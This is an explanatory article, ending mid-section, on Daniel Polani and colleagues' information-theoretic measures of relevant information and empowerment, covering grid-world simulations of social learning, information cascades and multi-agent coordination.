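# Daniel Polani's work on information and empowerment among interacting agents

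## How Polani measures what an agent knows and what it can do

Daniel Polani is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Hertfordshire in England. He and his co-authors study agents, meaning animals, robots or simulated creatures that sense their surroundings and act on them. They use information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. They use the term "relevant information" for the least an agent has to know about the world to act well, and "empowerment" for the influence it could have over what it later senses. Both quantities are easiest to understand for a single agent. When several agents share a world, both quantities are harder to calculate and arguably more interesting, because each agent's actions change what the others can learn and do.

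ART-AI's *Organisation of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop with Daniel Polani* (2025), a seminar announcement, credits both concepts to Polani's group. Polani heads Hertfordshire's Adaptive Systems Research Group, which Kerstin Dautenhahn and Chrystopher Nehaniv founded in 2000. He defined empowerment with Nehaniv and Alexander Klyubin, and Philippe Capdepuy extended it to several agents. Christoph Salge worked with Polani on what agents can learn by watching one another. Stas Tiomkin, now at Texas Tech University, developed ways to calculate empowerment for continuously moving systems. Almost all of their evidence comes from mathematical arguments and small simulations, many as simple as a dot moving on a grid.

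### The perception-action loop

Both measures start from the same picture of an agent. It has a sensor S, whose reading is all it can observe at a given moment, and an actuator A, whose setting is the action it takes. Everything else, including the environment, goes into a third variable, R, the rest of the world. At each time step the state of the world determines the sensor reading, perhaps with some noise. The agent picks an action in the light of that reading. The action and the present state of the world together produce the next state, and the next reading follows from that:

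Rₜ → Sₜ → Aₜ → Rₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₁ → …

This is the perception-action loop. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the field's first eight years, also gives a version in which the agent has a memory, so its action can depend on earlier readings as well as the current one. In both versions, the values of S, A and R are only labels. Nothing in the diagram marks one reading as food and another as danger, so a researcher who wants that distinction has to add it.

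### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value before anyone has looked:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over every value x that the variable can take, and the base-2 logarithm gives the entropy in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits, and a variable whose value is certain has 0 bits.

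Learning a second variable, Y, may remove some of the uncertainty about X. Whatever remains on average is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), and the amount removed is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The two expressions on the right are always equal. You learn exactly as many bits about a barometer reading from the weather as you learn about the weather from the reading. Because of this symmetry, mutual information alone cannot show which variable influences the other.

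Channel capacity can. A channel is a rule that gives, for each input x, the probability of each output y. How much information gets through depends on the channel and also on how the sender uses it. Take a perfect wire that carries either a 0 or a 1. A sender who only ever transmits 1s conveys nothing, since the receiver already knows what is coming, while a sender who picks 0 and 1 with equal probability conveys 1 bit per signal. The capacity is the best that any sender could manage:

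C = max I(X;Y), over all input distributions p(x)

The wire's capacity is 1 bit, even on a day when it carries only 1s. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, note that capacity, unlike mutual information, assumes complete control over the input. It therefore measures influence in one direction, from cause to effect.

### Relevant information

Polani, Martinetz and Kim (2001), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance*, first set out to measure how much of the information in the world matters to an agent. Their approach requires a utility function, a number for each combination of world state and action that records how good that action is in that state. Relevant information is then the smallest mutual information between world state and action that still lets the agent choose a best action every time:

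relevant information = min I(R;A), over all strategies p(a|r) that use only optimal actions

Suppose the world has four equally likely states, and each has a different best action. An agent that always acts correctly must tell all four apart, which takes 2 bits of information. If the first two states share one best action and the last two share another, the agent only has to know which pair the current state belongs to, which takes 1 bit. If every action does equally well in every state, the agent needs 0 bits.

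The minimum in the definition excludes information that an agent's actions carry but that it doesn't need. If the 1-bit world has further actions that are just as good, an agent could take a different one in each of the four states without losing any utility. Its actions would then carry 2 bits about the world, although it needs only 1. The 2001 method did not exclude this extra information, because it assumed that an agent spreads its choices evenly over all the optimal actions. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006), in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, give a case with two equally likely states. In one, only action 1 is optimal, and in the other, actions 1 and 2 are equally good. If the agent spreads its choices evenly, its actions carry about 0.31 bits about the state. An agent that always takes action 1 does just as well without any information about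 the state, so the 2006 definition, with its explicit minimum, gives 0 bits.

The same paper deals with a second difficulty, which it illustrates with a quiz show. A contestant faces two doors. One hides 100,000 units of prize money and the other nothing, and either door is equally likely to be the good one. Choosing correctly takes 1 bit. If the worse door hides 99,999 units, choosing the strictly better one still takes 1 bit, although hardly anyone would go to much trouble to obtain it. Relevant information is an amount and not a value, so it does not register how much is at stake. Polani and colleagues therefore let the agent settle for less than the maximum utility. They look for the strategy that minimises

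I(R;A) − β E[U(R,A)]

where E[U(R,A)] is the expected utility and β sets how much weight it gets against the cost of information. A very large β brings back the strictly optimal strategy. A smaller one lets the agent ignore distinctions that gain it little.

If the right action in the four-state world earns a reward of 2 and the right action for the neighbouring state earns 1, an agent with 2 bits averages 2, while an agent with 1 bit, enough to know which pair of states it is in, averages 1.5. In other cases an agent can give up more information and lose much less. The 2006 paper models a colony of cells that must reach a threshold size before it can reproduce. At each step the colony commits some of its cells to growth, a gamble that either doubles them or kills them, and the number it holds back shrinks by a fixed proportion. When that proportion is one half, the optimal strategy uses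 4.84 bits about the colony's current size and succeeds with an average probability of about 0.28. A softer strategy uses 1.73 bits and succeeds with a probability of about 0.27. These figures are calculated from an abstract model that ignores the resources a colony would use to obtain the information, but they show that most of the information needed for optimal play can add very little to the chance of success.

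Because mutual information is symmetric, the bits an agent needs to act well are also bits an onlooker could read from its actions.

### Empowerment

Designers usually write a new utility function for each task. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that would apply to any agent before anyone had given it a task. They had noticed that very different kinds of success involve having more options, and they summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." For example, a chimpanzee with high status has a wider choice of mates, a person with money can take up more activities, and players of the board game Othello do well to keep many moves available.

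To turn this into a number, they treat the world as a channel. The agent's actions are the input and its own later sensor reading is the output. Empowerment over n steps is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all distributions of action sequences

In the basic version, the agent commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance. The calculation also ignores whatever rule the agent normally follows. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. The actions have to be set independently of everything else because otherwise a correlation could be mistaken for an effect. For example, someone who puts up an umbrella whenever clouds gather will find that umbrellas go together with later rain, even though the umbrella does not cause the rain.

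When each action sequence has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different final readings the agent can bring about. Knowing the action sequence leaves no uncertainty about the final reading, so the mutual information equals the entropy of that reading. This entropy is greatest when every reachable reading is equally likely.

For example, suppose an agent on a square grid has a sensor that reports its position, and it can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In open space these five actions lead to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it was, just as staying put does. The five actions then have only three distinguishable outcomes, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Beside a single straight wall it is log₂ 4 = 2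 bits, and in a dead end with one exit it is 1 bit.

Over longer horizons, many sequences end in the same place. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences, but in open space they lead to only 61 cells, which gives a capacity of 5.93 bits. If the moves are unreliable, counting cells no longer works, because two sequences may have overlapping outcomes. The capacity must then be computed numerically, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of the action sequences until the mutual information stops rising.

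An agent that seeks empowerment uses it to score states. It works out which states its next action could lead to, calculates the empowerment of each, and goes where the score is highest. Salge and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from following the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity, which would have the agent wander more or less at random. If it sought empowerment, the agent in the corner would move out along a wall (from 1.58 to 2 bits) and then into the open (2.32 bits). Once there, with no walls within reach, it would have no reason to prefer one cell to another.

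The score depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent could push, and calculated five-step empowerment for every starting cell. With a sensor that reported only the agent's own position, the result was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. When the sensor also reported the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits close to the box. The agent's physical abilities were identical in the two cases. It could now tell apart outcomes that had looked the same before, and an agent seeking empowerment would have gone to the box instead of ignoring it. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, write this choice into the definition, with a term that selects which parts of its future state an agent seeks to control. (In their setting other agents' actions also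 interfere with that control.)

Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a cell with walls two steps away in every direction scores the same as one in an open field. A longer horizon brings more distant features into the score, but a horizon that is too long can make the score the same everywhere. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead may be able to reach every cell from every other. Its empowerment is then log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands, so it has no basis for preferring one move over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods": an agent that can do and perceive everything finds no structure in its world to guide it. They regard the choice of suitable limits as an open research question. An empowerment figure therefore means little without the sensor and horizon used to compute it,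 and the measure is universal only in the sense that the formula is the same for every agent, since someone still has to choose the sensor and the horizon.

### Goals and the lack of them

Relevant information is the information an agent must take in from the world to achieve a goal, so it is defined only once a goal is given. Empowerment measures how much information the agent could send out into the world and receive back through its sensor, and it requires no goal. If food on the grid is equally likely to be in any of the four cells next to an agent in open space, the agent needs 2 bits to step straight to it. If the food is always to the north, the agent needs 0 bits. Its one-step empowerment, with a sensor for position only, is 2.32 bits in both cases, and would be the same without any food.

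Empowerment does not depend on a goal, so it can be used where no task exists, but this also limits what it can do. Salge and colleagues report that it has worked on problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the states a designer would want happen to offer many options. They add that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state that offers few options, such as reaching food at the end of a narrow tunnel. They suggest that animals may have evolved to behave as if they maximised empowerment when they have no specific goal, but describe the existing work on this as inconclusive.

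Empowerment, then, rises with the number of outcomes an agent can produce and tell apart, whether or not any of them is good. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove by construction that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can prefer an interface with broad influence over things that serve none of the person's possible goals to one through which the person could attain every goal. In a deterministic environment, for example, a control panel with a thousand distinguishable settings, all useless to its owner, gives the owner almost 10 bits of empowerment, while a panel with four buttons that each reliably deliver one of the four things the owner might want gives only 2. Klyubin and colleagues' condition of "everything else being equal" excludes this comparison, since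 the panels differ in other respects, but the formula does not enforce this condition.

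## Digested information: why it pays to watch another agent

Cooperation, imitation and teaching only help animals that can already tell other animals apart from the rest of the world, pay attention to them and make some sense of what they do. Evolution cannot build these abilities for a benefit that arrives many generations later, so each needs an advantage of its own when it first appears. In *Digested Information as an Information Theoretic Motivation for Social Interaction*, Salge and Polani (2011) look for such an advantage in the simplest social act, watching another agent. They assume that organisms try to get as much relevant information as their senses allow, and they argue that other agents' actions are an unusually good source of it. They use "digested information" to mean relevant information that an agent has taken from the world and that others can read from its actions.

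### The argument

An agent profits from relevant information only by acting on it. An animal that notices a predator but carries on as before gains nothing from noticing. A successful agent's actions must therefore carry at least the relevant information for its level of success, and because mutual information is symmetric, an onlooker can in principle recover that information by watching. Salge's doctoral thesis, *Information-Theoretic Models of Social Interaction*, gives the example of an agent running from a fire. Its movement reveals which way to run, which is what an onlooker needs to know, even though it does not reveal whether the danger is a fire or a predator.

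Better performance requires at least as much information as worse performance. Any strategy that reaches a high payoff also meets every lower target, so the minimum information needed cannot fall as the target rises. This suggests that it is best to watch successful agents, although it gives only a lower bound on the information they display. A clumsy agent may display more information than it needs, and it could improve while displaying less.

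Actions may also be a more concentrated source of information than the rest of the world, because an agent usually has few actions and the world has a great many states. Salge compares this to a donor who wants to back the winner of a two-way election before the result is known. Finding out which candidate another, well-informed donor has already paid may settle the question, whereas asking one voter reveals very little about the outcome, even though both give a yes-or-no answer.

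Finally, an agent with a memory can act on something it saw earlier or elsewhere. In *Digested Information, a Non-Semantic Motivation for Agent-Agent Interaction*, Salge describes memory as a channel from a distant source to the agent's present actions. By watching those actions, an onlooker can learn things it could not have sensed itself at that place and time.

Digested information is a by-product of actions an agent takes for its own benefit, unlike a deliberate signal, which is an action chosen for its effect on the receiver. Biologists, including Étienne Danchin, had already described such by-products as "inadvertent social information". Bees, for example, forage better in an area where experienced bees are already at work, even without the dances they use to communicate. Salge and Polani add a reason to expect digested information wherever agents need to know something about the world,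 and a way to measure it in bits.

### Fishworld

They tested the argument in a simulation called Fishworld. An agent moves one cell at a time on a 25-by-25 grid whose opposite edges join up, searching for the one cell that contains food. It sees the five-by-five square of cells centred on its own, and the search ends when the food comes into view.

The agent stores the probability that the food is in each cell. These probabilities start out equal and drop to zero where the agent has looked and found nothing. On each move, it takes whichever of the four directions has the largest expected reduction in its uncertainty about the food's location, breaking ties at random. This rule is a version of infotaxis, which Vergassola and colleagues proposed in 2007 to explain how a moth could trace a faint scent. Over 50,000 trials, the agents took about 76 turns on average, compared with about 450 for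 agents that moved at random.

No agent that relies only on what it sees itself can average less than 57.6 turns. It has a 1 in 25 chance of seeing the food before it moves. After that, each move reveals at most five new cells, so searching the remaining 600 cells takes at least 120 moves. The food is equally likely to be found at any point in that search, so the average is 60 moves in the other 24 cases out of 25, and 60 × 24/25 = 57.6. Infotaxis takes longer than this mainly because it looks only one step ahead. When all the cells around an agent have already been searched, it expects no new information from a step in any direction, so it wanders at random until it reaches unsearched cells.

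Salge and Polani then measured how much information about the food an onlooker gains from seeing a single move. They found about 0.1 bits, compared with about 0.01 bits from looking at a single cell. A move has four possible values and a cell only two, so a move has twice the capacity, and they estimated that it provides roughly five times as much information per bit of capacity. Part of that advantage comes from rounding, because the exact value for a cell in a world of 625 cells is 0.017 bits, which reduces the advantage to about three times. By the same calculation, the five new cells that an agent can uncover with one step provide about 0.09 bits at the start of a search, so seeing one other agent move is about as informative as taking one extra step. Both amounts are small compared with the 9.3 bits needed to locate the food.

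Agents that could see further found the food sooner, and their moves carried more information. Salge found the same pattern, though weaker, when agents with unchanged eyesight planned more steps ahead. This supports the idea that better agents are more informative, at least in this task.

Salge also separated what an onlooker learns from an agent's position from what it learns from the agent's move. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, an infotaxis agent revealed 0.130 bits in total, 0.045 from its position and 0.084 from its move. An agent that moved at random revealed almost as much, 0.125 bits, but 0.113 of that came from its position and only 0.012 from its move. Position is informative however an agent chooses its steps, because an agent that is still searching has not found food nearby. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much information an agent has digested. The information from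 the move is a better measure, and it was seven times larger for the infotaxis agent.

The information in an agent's position is related to stigmergy, in which an agent changes its surroundings and the change later carries information. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv studied stigmergy in 2004 as a way for an agent to pass information to itself through the environment. An agent can use the traces it leaves without anyone else present, but digested information becomes useful only when a second agent observes the first one's actions.

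### Reading other agents' moves

In the social version of Fishworld, all the agents look for the same food, and each can see the last move of any agent within its view. The observing agent uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities with evidence, to infer where the food might be from that move. If agents usually step north when food is three cells to their north, then seeing an agent step north makes it more likely that there is food three cells north of where that agent started. Agents disappear once they find the food, so others cannot follow an agent that has already succeeded.

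Agents took about 65 turns in groups of 10 and 48.9 in groups of 95, the best result. The number of turns slowly rose again in larger groups.

A search time below 57.6 turns is faster than even a perfect solitary searcher could achieve, so the extra information must have come from the other agents, who had gathered it in places the watcher had not seen. The 65-turn result on its own would be weak evidence of this, because infotaxis wastes moves and the other agents might only have moved the searcher out of areas it had already covered.

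Salge and Polani suggested two reasons why very large groups do worse. An agent that sees others approaching from every side can conclude that there is no food just beyond its view in any direction. It then expects no information from any move and wanders at random. False information may also spread, because the agents treat each move they see as independent evidence, which it often isn't. If one agent goes north by chance and three others follow it, an onlooker counts four pieces of evidence when there is only one.

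Salge's thesis later examined both explanations, and the results favour the first. In groups of 200, the moves that agents saw brought their estimates closer to the truth on average, so false beliefs are unlikely to have slowed them down. However, agents had more turns on which they learned nothing. In groups of 40 in which every agent watched the others, these observations did mislead them, moving an agent's estimate about 0.15 bits further from the truth each turn on average. The agents still found the food faster than they would have alone, because they went to look where the others seemed to be heading and corrected the mistake using what they saw for themselves.

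Watching other agents also changes how a group moves. Craig Reynolds's 1987 "boids" program produces lifelike flocks from three rules: match your neighbours' direction, avoid crowding them and stay close to them. In *Local Information Maximisation creates Emergent Flocking Behaviour*, Salge and Polani asked whether agents designed only to gain information would flock without being given these rules. They put 20 agents on a 20-by-20 grid, where the food had a 3% chance of moving at each step and agents could block one another.

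| Behaviour | Alignment (0 to 1) | Other agents in view | Collisions per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.23 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Infotaxis alone | 0.29 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| Infotaxis and watching others | 0.39 | 1.68 | 0.49 |

Agents that watched one another stayed closer together but collided much less. Seeing a neighbour go north makes north look more promising, so directions converge. The neighbour has already searched the cells around it, so other agents have little reason to get very close. Agents that head the same way at the same speed also stay together, although nothing in their programming makes them seek company. The change in alignment is modest, and the study did not run Reynolds's own rules for comparison, so the result shows only a tendency towards flocking. Salge and Polani also saw a danger that two agents with no information could each take the other's movement as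 a reason to keep going, and become increasingly confident without any evidence.

### When everyone watches everyone

Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don’t Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, studied this danger in a simpler world. Ten agents look for treasure in ten locations. Each turn an agent visits one location, and the others may see where it goes but not what it finds. A new agent that knows nothing replaces any agent that finds the treasure. Performance is the share of visits that go to the treasure's location, so random guessing scores 0.1.

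Here, checking a location gives 0.468 bits of information, while seeing where another agent goes gives 0.042. An agent has as many possible actions as the world has states, so it doesn't have to compress what it knows. The claim that another agent's moves are the denser source of information depends on the world and doesn't follow from the rest of the argument.

Watching still helped a great deal while the treasure stayed in one place. A solitary agent scored 0.18, and a single watcher among nine agents that ignored one another scored 0.30. When all ten watched, they scored 0.99, because each newcomer followed the others to the treasure, so the group still knew where it was after the agents who had found it were gone.

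The researchers then gave the treasure a 1% chance of moving each turn, so a sensible agent had to allow that a location it had found empty might now hold the treasure. Allowing for this raised a solitary agent's score from about 0.15 to 0.18. But when agents that did this also watched one another, their score fell to 0.1, no better than guessing. The whole population kept visiting the same location and found treasure only when it happened to move there. No agent could rule the location out for good, so seeing everyone else go there soon outweighed having found it empty. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people copy choices that were themselves copied and rest on very little first-hand evidence.

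The remedy was for each agent to ignore most of what the others did. When each agent had a 30% chance of seeing any given move, the population scored 0.32, but at 50% and above the score was back to 0.1. Salge and Polani also varied the rate for one agent while keeping the rest at 30%, and that agent did best at about 30% too. They concluded that a population could settle at this rate, since no agent would gain by changing its own rate.

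In *Non-Cooperativity in Bayesian Social Learning*, Palasek (2014) disputed that conclusion. Palasek's model has 15 agents and 15 locations, the agents act in random order, and they remember the treasure's location once they find it. Moderate watching was again best for the group, with an optimum of about 20%, but an agent that watched more than the others did better. According to the curve that Palasek fitted to the simulations, the best response to a population watching at 20% is to watch at about 50%, and the best response matches the population's rate only at about 34%. An agent keeps the benefit of its extra watching, while the whole group shares the slightly higher risk of a cascade. Palasek compares this to the overuse of a common pasture. The two models differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. In both, a group can watch too much,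 but whether self-interested agents would stop at the right point seems to depend on the details of the model.

### When the assumptions fail

All the agents in these simulations want the same thing. If an onlooker wanted water, and the location of water were unrelated to the location of food, it could learn nothing about where to find water by watching food-seekers, and it would go wrong if it treated their movements as clues. The agents' goals need not be identical, as long as the information they need is related. Salge and Polani mention field research on whether great tits learn from blue tits, a similar species with somewhat different needs, but they leave open how quickly the benefit shrinks as needs diverge.

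The agents also start out knowing how to interpret what they see. The researchers recorded 50,000 searches by agents that watched nobody, and gave every social agent the resulting statistics on how moves relate to food. Symmetry guarantees that an action contains the information, but not that an onlooker can decode it. If an agent turns left when the food is in one place and right when it is in another, its turn carries 1 bit, but an onlooker that doesn't know which turn goes with which place gets none of it. To learn this, the onlooker would have to see moves and food together many times. Salge suggests that learning or evolution could supply this knowledge, but Fishworld simulates neither. It shows how much an agent benefits from reading others once it can. Evolution could therefore favor the ability, but much of the original question about first steps remains unanswered.

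Agents in Fishworld have no reason to hide what they know, because the food never runs out and they don't get in each other's way. If food were scarce, an agent might prefer to keep its knowledge to itself. Salge and Polani reply that it can choose the least revealing of several equally good strategies, but it cannot reveal less than the relevant information for its level of performance without performing worse. If losing food to rivals would hurt it more than searching badly, it is rational to search badly.

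This limit applies to how much an agent's actions reveal, but onlookers can still misread them. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the food, and onlookers have learned to associate one with a different site. The agent can take that route without travelling any farther. Its actions still carry the information, but the onlookers will go to the wrong place until they learn the new pattern.

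## Empowerment when several agents act in the same world

In the basic version of Fishworld, agents never interfered with each other. In most worlds they do, so what one agent can do depends on what the others are doing. An agent that seeks only its own empowerment might end up cooperating with its neighbours or crowding them out.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, simulated agents that could block one another on a grid. Two agents gained empowerment only when they both blocked and sensed each other. With more agents, empowerment peaked at an intermediate density. The sensors detected only other agents, so a lone agent could not perceive any effect of its moves, and an agent in a dense crowd could not move. In a further simulation, 1,000 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells each moved to wherever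 they expected the most empowerment. They formed dense clusters, some with a ring of agents around them, but the clusters did not last. Gathering changed the statistics that guided the agents, which changed their behaviour.

Capdepuy (2010) measured agents' empowerment in a similar simulation for the doctoral thesis *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*. Agents that moved at random had 0.40 bits of empowerment, and selfish agents had between 0.53 and 0.60. A rule evolved to benefit all the agents gave them 1.38 bits. Selfish agents therefore got at most about a fifth of the evolved rule's improvement over random movement, probably because an agent that moved to a better spot often restricted the movement of the agents around it.

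### Rival and shared interests

Salge and colleagues conclude that the outcome of selfish empowerment "depends heavily on the scenario". In one example from Capdepuy's thesis, two agents stand outside a bathroom with room for one. While it is empty, each can go in or stay out, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. Once one agent is inside, it can stay or leave and still has 1 bit, but the other can only wait and has 0 bits. Their combined empowerment is highest if both stay outside. But each has a reason to go in, because only the agent inside can be sure of keeping its options.

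The other example replaces the bathroom with a well that nobody can leave without help. An agent in the well has 0 bits of empowerment, so both agents want to stay out and their interests coincide. But if one falls in, the other has no reason to rescue it, because it has 1 bit whether it helps or not.

Capdepuy also built worlds in which two agents act at the same time, and looked for Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own. In the world with rival interests, each agent has more control in a different state of the environment. In the world with shared interests, the same state is good for both. A third world is a mountain where an agent can climb down to any lower level, so agents higher up have more options. An attempt to climb up succeeds 10% of the time alone and 70% of the time with help from an agent just above. This world was too large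 for the equilibrium analysis, so Capdepuy ran a computer search that improved each agent's strategy in turn.

| World | Selfish agents (bits each) | Best found (bits each) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival interests | 0.06 | about 0.15 |
| Shared interests | 0.16, 0.23, 0.44 or 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mountain | typically 0.66 or 1.10 | 1.55 |

Selfish agents can reach the best outcome when their interests coincide, but they can also get stuck at less than a third of it. On the mountain, the best result came from a search that maximised the sum of the two agents' empowerment. Capdepuy suggests that the selfish climbers looked only one step ahead and so could not see the later benefit of helping, though the search method may also have been a cause.

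### Two agents sharing one channel

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, asked how much a pair of agents could gain by coordinating. They modelled the pair as a multiple-access channel, in which several senders share one receiver. The inputs are the two agents' actions, A and B, and the output is the next state of the world, R. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that the agents act only once, at the same moment and from a fixed starting state, and that both perceive the whole resulting state.

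Coordination here means the mutual information between the two actions, I(A;B). It is 0 bits if the agents choose independently. If each has two equally likely actions and they always choose the same one, it is 1 bit. The capacity of the channel depends on whether the agents may coordinate:

capacity with independent actions = max I(A,B;R), over all p(a)p(b)

capacity with coordinated actions = max I(A,B;R), over all p(a,b)

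Permission to coordinate can never lower the capacity, because the agents can still choose to act independently. To see how it can raise it, suppose each agent chooses 0 or 1 and the world shows only the sum. These are the best probabilities in each case:

| Actions of A and B | Sum | Independent | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
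| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The actions fully determine the sum, so the information the pair conveys equals the entropy of the sum. If the agents act independently, the sum is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each, which gives 1.5 bits. If they choose the same action two-thirds of the time, all three sums are equally likely and the capacity rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. This requires 0.082 bits of coordination and increases the capacity by 0.085 bits.

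Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the gain never to exceed the coordination, and they left the reason for this exception open. In this example, two opposing effects of coordination explain it. When the sum is 1, an observer cannot tell which agent chose the 1, and so lacks 1 bit. This happens half the time with independent actions and a third of the time with coordinated ones, so coordination reduces the average loss by 0.167 bits. It also makes the agents' actions less varied, which removes 0.082 bits and leaves a net gain of 0.085 bits.

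In most of the channels they sampled, the gain in capacity was no larger than the amount of coordination. Coordination never more than doubled the capacity, and they conjecture that it never can. One of their examples reaches that limit. Its channel outputs the agents' action if both choose the same one, and a random 0 or 1 if they choose differently. Independent agents can convey at most 0.5 bits through this channel, while agents that always match can convey 1 bit.

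Agents that act at the same moment can coordinate only through something they both already know, such as the colour of a traffic light. Given the colour, each agent chooses without knowing the other's choice, so the pair can convey no more than independent agents could, either for that colour or on average over all colours. An observer who can see the light therefore learns at most 1.5 bits from the sum, as before. Coordination increases the pair's combined effect on the world, but the extra information comes from the common signal, not the agents.

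A common signal can still help agents share a channel, by letting them take turns. Capdepuy and colleagues distinguish three kinds of channel by what coordination does in them:

- In a non-interfering channel, each agent controls a separate feature of the world, and coordination gains them nothing.
- In a weakly interfering channel, coordination does not raise the capacity but allows the agents to divide it in new ways. For example, the world might show only whether two binary actions differ. If one agent keeps still, the other can convey 1 bit, and a common signal that tells them whose turn it is lets each convey half a bit on average.
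- In a strongly interfering channel, coordination raises the capacity itself, as it does when the world shows only the sum.

A small difference in the actions available to agents may change the kind of channel they share. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a line where they could collide. When the agents could only step left or right, the channel was non-interfering at every distance tested, with a capacity of 2 bits. When they could also stay put, adjacent agents had a strongly interfering channel, and coordination raised its capacity from 2.5 to about 2.58 bits. With two empty cells between them, they could not collide in one step, and coordination made no difference.

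The researchers expected that agents seeking empowerment would spontaneously begin to coordinate. The mathematics only partly supports this, because the extra capacity belongs to the pair and a selfish agent has no direct reason to increase it. In a world with memory, coordination might also help agents reach states where each has more control, as it did on the mountain. However, the 2012 model covers only a single step.

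Coordination in this sense also differs from cooperation. In Capdepuy's world of shared interests, the best strategies used 0.72 bits of coordination, but only because both agents were responding to the same state, and the good and bad states required different actions. Harder, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *Two Agents Acting as One*, therefore also measured the coordination that remains once the state of the world is known. Their two agents had to reach a pair of neighbouring cells on a small grid. When the agents could use all the relevant information, almost none of this coordination remained, and separate controllers did as well as a shared one. A shared controller did better only when the agents could process little information. It then linked their moves directly, and in a narrow corridor they always moved in opposite directions.

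A designer who wants a group to cooperate can maximise the group's empowerment directly. Clements and Polani did this in *Empowerment as a Generic Utility Function for Agents*, using a simplified simulation of Ultimate Frisbee, a team sport played with a flying disc. They counted the states that two teammates could reach together, treating the pair as one agent. Players who looked at least three steps ahead passed the disc to each other, because a teammate with the disc has many possible throws. They weren't instructed to pass, but the measure already gave each player a reason to increase the other's options.

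*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, notes that agents do not automatically maximise their joint empowerment when each maximises its own. It adds that two agents could both achieve high empowerment by exchanging arbitrary messages, without doing anything useful together.

### Giving each agent its own channel

The 2012 model assumes that both agents perceive the whole world. Shah and colleagues instead start from agents that each want to control their own future, such as the angle of their own body. This makes the world an interference channel, in which each sender has its own receiver and the other senders' signals reach it as noise. In the simplest case, with one action and one sensor reading, an agent's empowerment is

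E = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference))

where each quantity is a variance, a measure of how much the reading fluctuates for that reason. If the signal is 3 and the sensor noise is 1, an agent on its own has ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. If another agent's actions add interference of 2, this falls to ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit.

Real movements rarely follow such a simple formula, so Shah and colleagues use a linear approximation. They calculate where the whole system would go if nobody acted, and then how far a small push by each agent at each moment would shift every agent's final state. They put these effects in a table, where some entries describe an agent's effect on itself and the others describe the interference between agents. The effects of small pushes roughly add up, but the approximation becomes less reliable as the pushes get larger.

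Each agent also has limited power, meaning a cap on the average squared size of its actions. It has to divide this power among different patterns of action, some of which stand out from the noise better than others. The best division comes from a method called water-filling, which treats power as water poured into a tank with an uneven floor. The height of the floor under each pattern is the noise in that pattern relative to the agent's influence, and the water fills the deepest parts first. If two patterns have floors at heights 1 and 3 and the agent has 4 units of power, the water settles at a height of 4. The agent puts 3 units into the quieter pattern and 1 into the noisier one. With 2 units or less, it would put everything into the quieter pattern.

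When several agents act, each one's choice changes the noise for the others. If a neighbour's actions raised the noise floor in the first pattern from 1 to 5, the agent's best division would switch to 1 unit in the first pattern and 3 in the second. That would change the interference at the neighbour's sensor. In iterative water-filling, the agents take turns recalculating their divisions while the others hold theirs fixed, until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its own division.

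This equilibrium concerns hypothetical actions, used only to calculate how much influence each agent has. The agents choose their real actions in a separate step. An agent with an egoistic policy takes the action that most increases its own empowerment, and an agent with an altruistic policy takes the action that most increases the empowerment of another agent chosen in advance by the researchers. Both kinds of agent choose as if all the others were about to do nothing. They cannot anticipate a rival's move or help in the hope of getting help back, so any cooperation does not come from bargaining or reciprocity.

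### Two tied pendulums

Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums side by side, with an elastic tendon linking their tips. Each agent controls a motor at the hinge of one pendulum and senses that pendulum's angle. Its empowerment tends to be high when its pendulum is upright, because a small push can then send the pendulum a long way in either direction. The researchers varied the strength of the two motors and recorded which pendulums ended up within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical.

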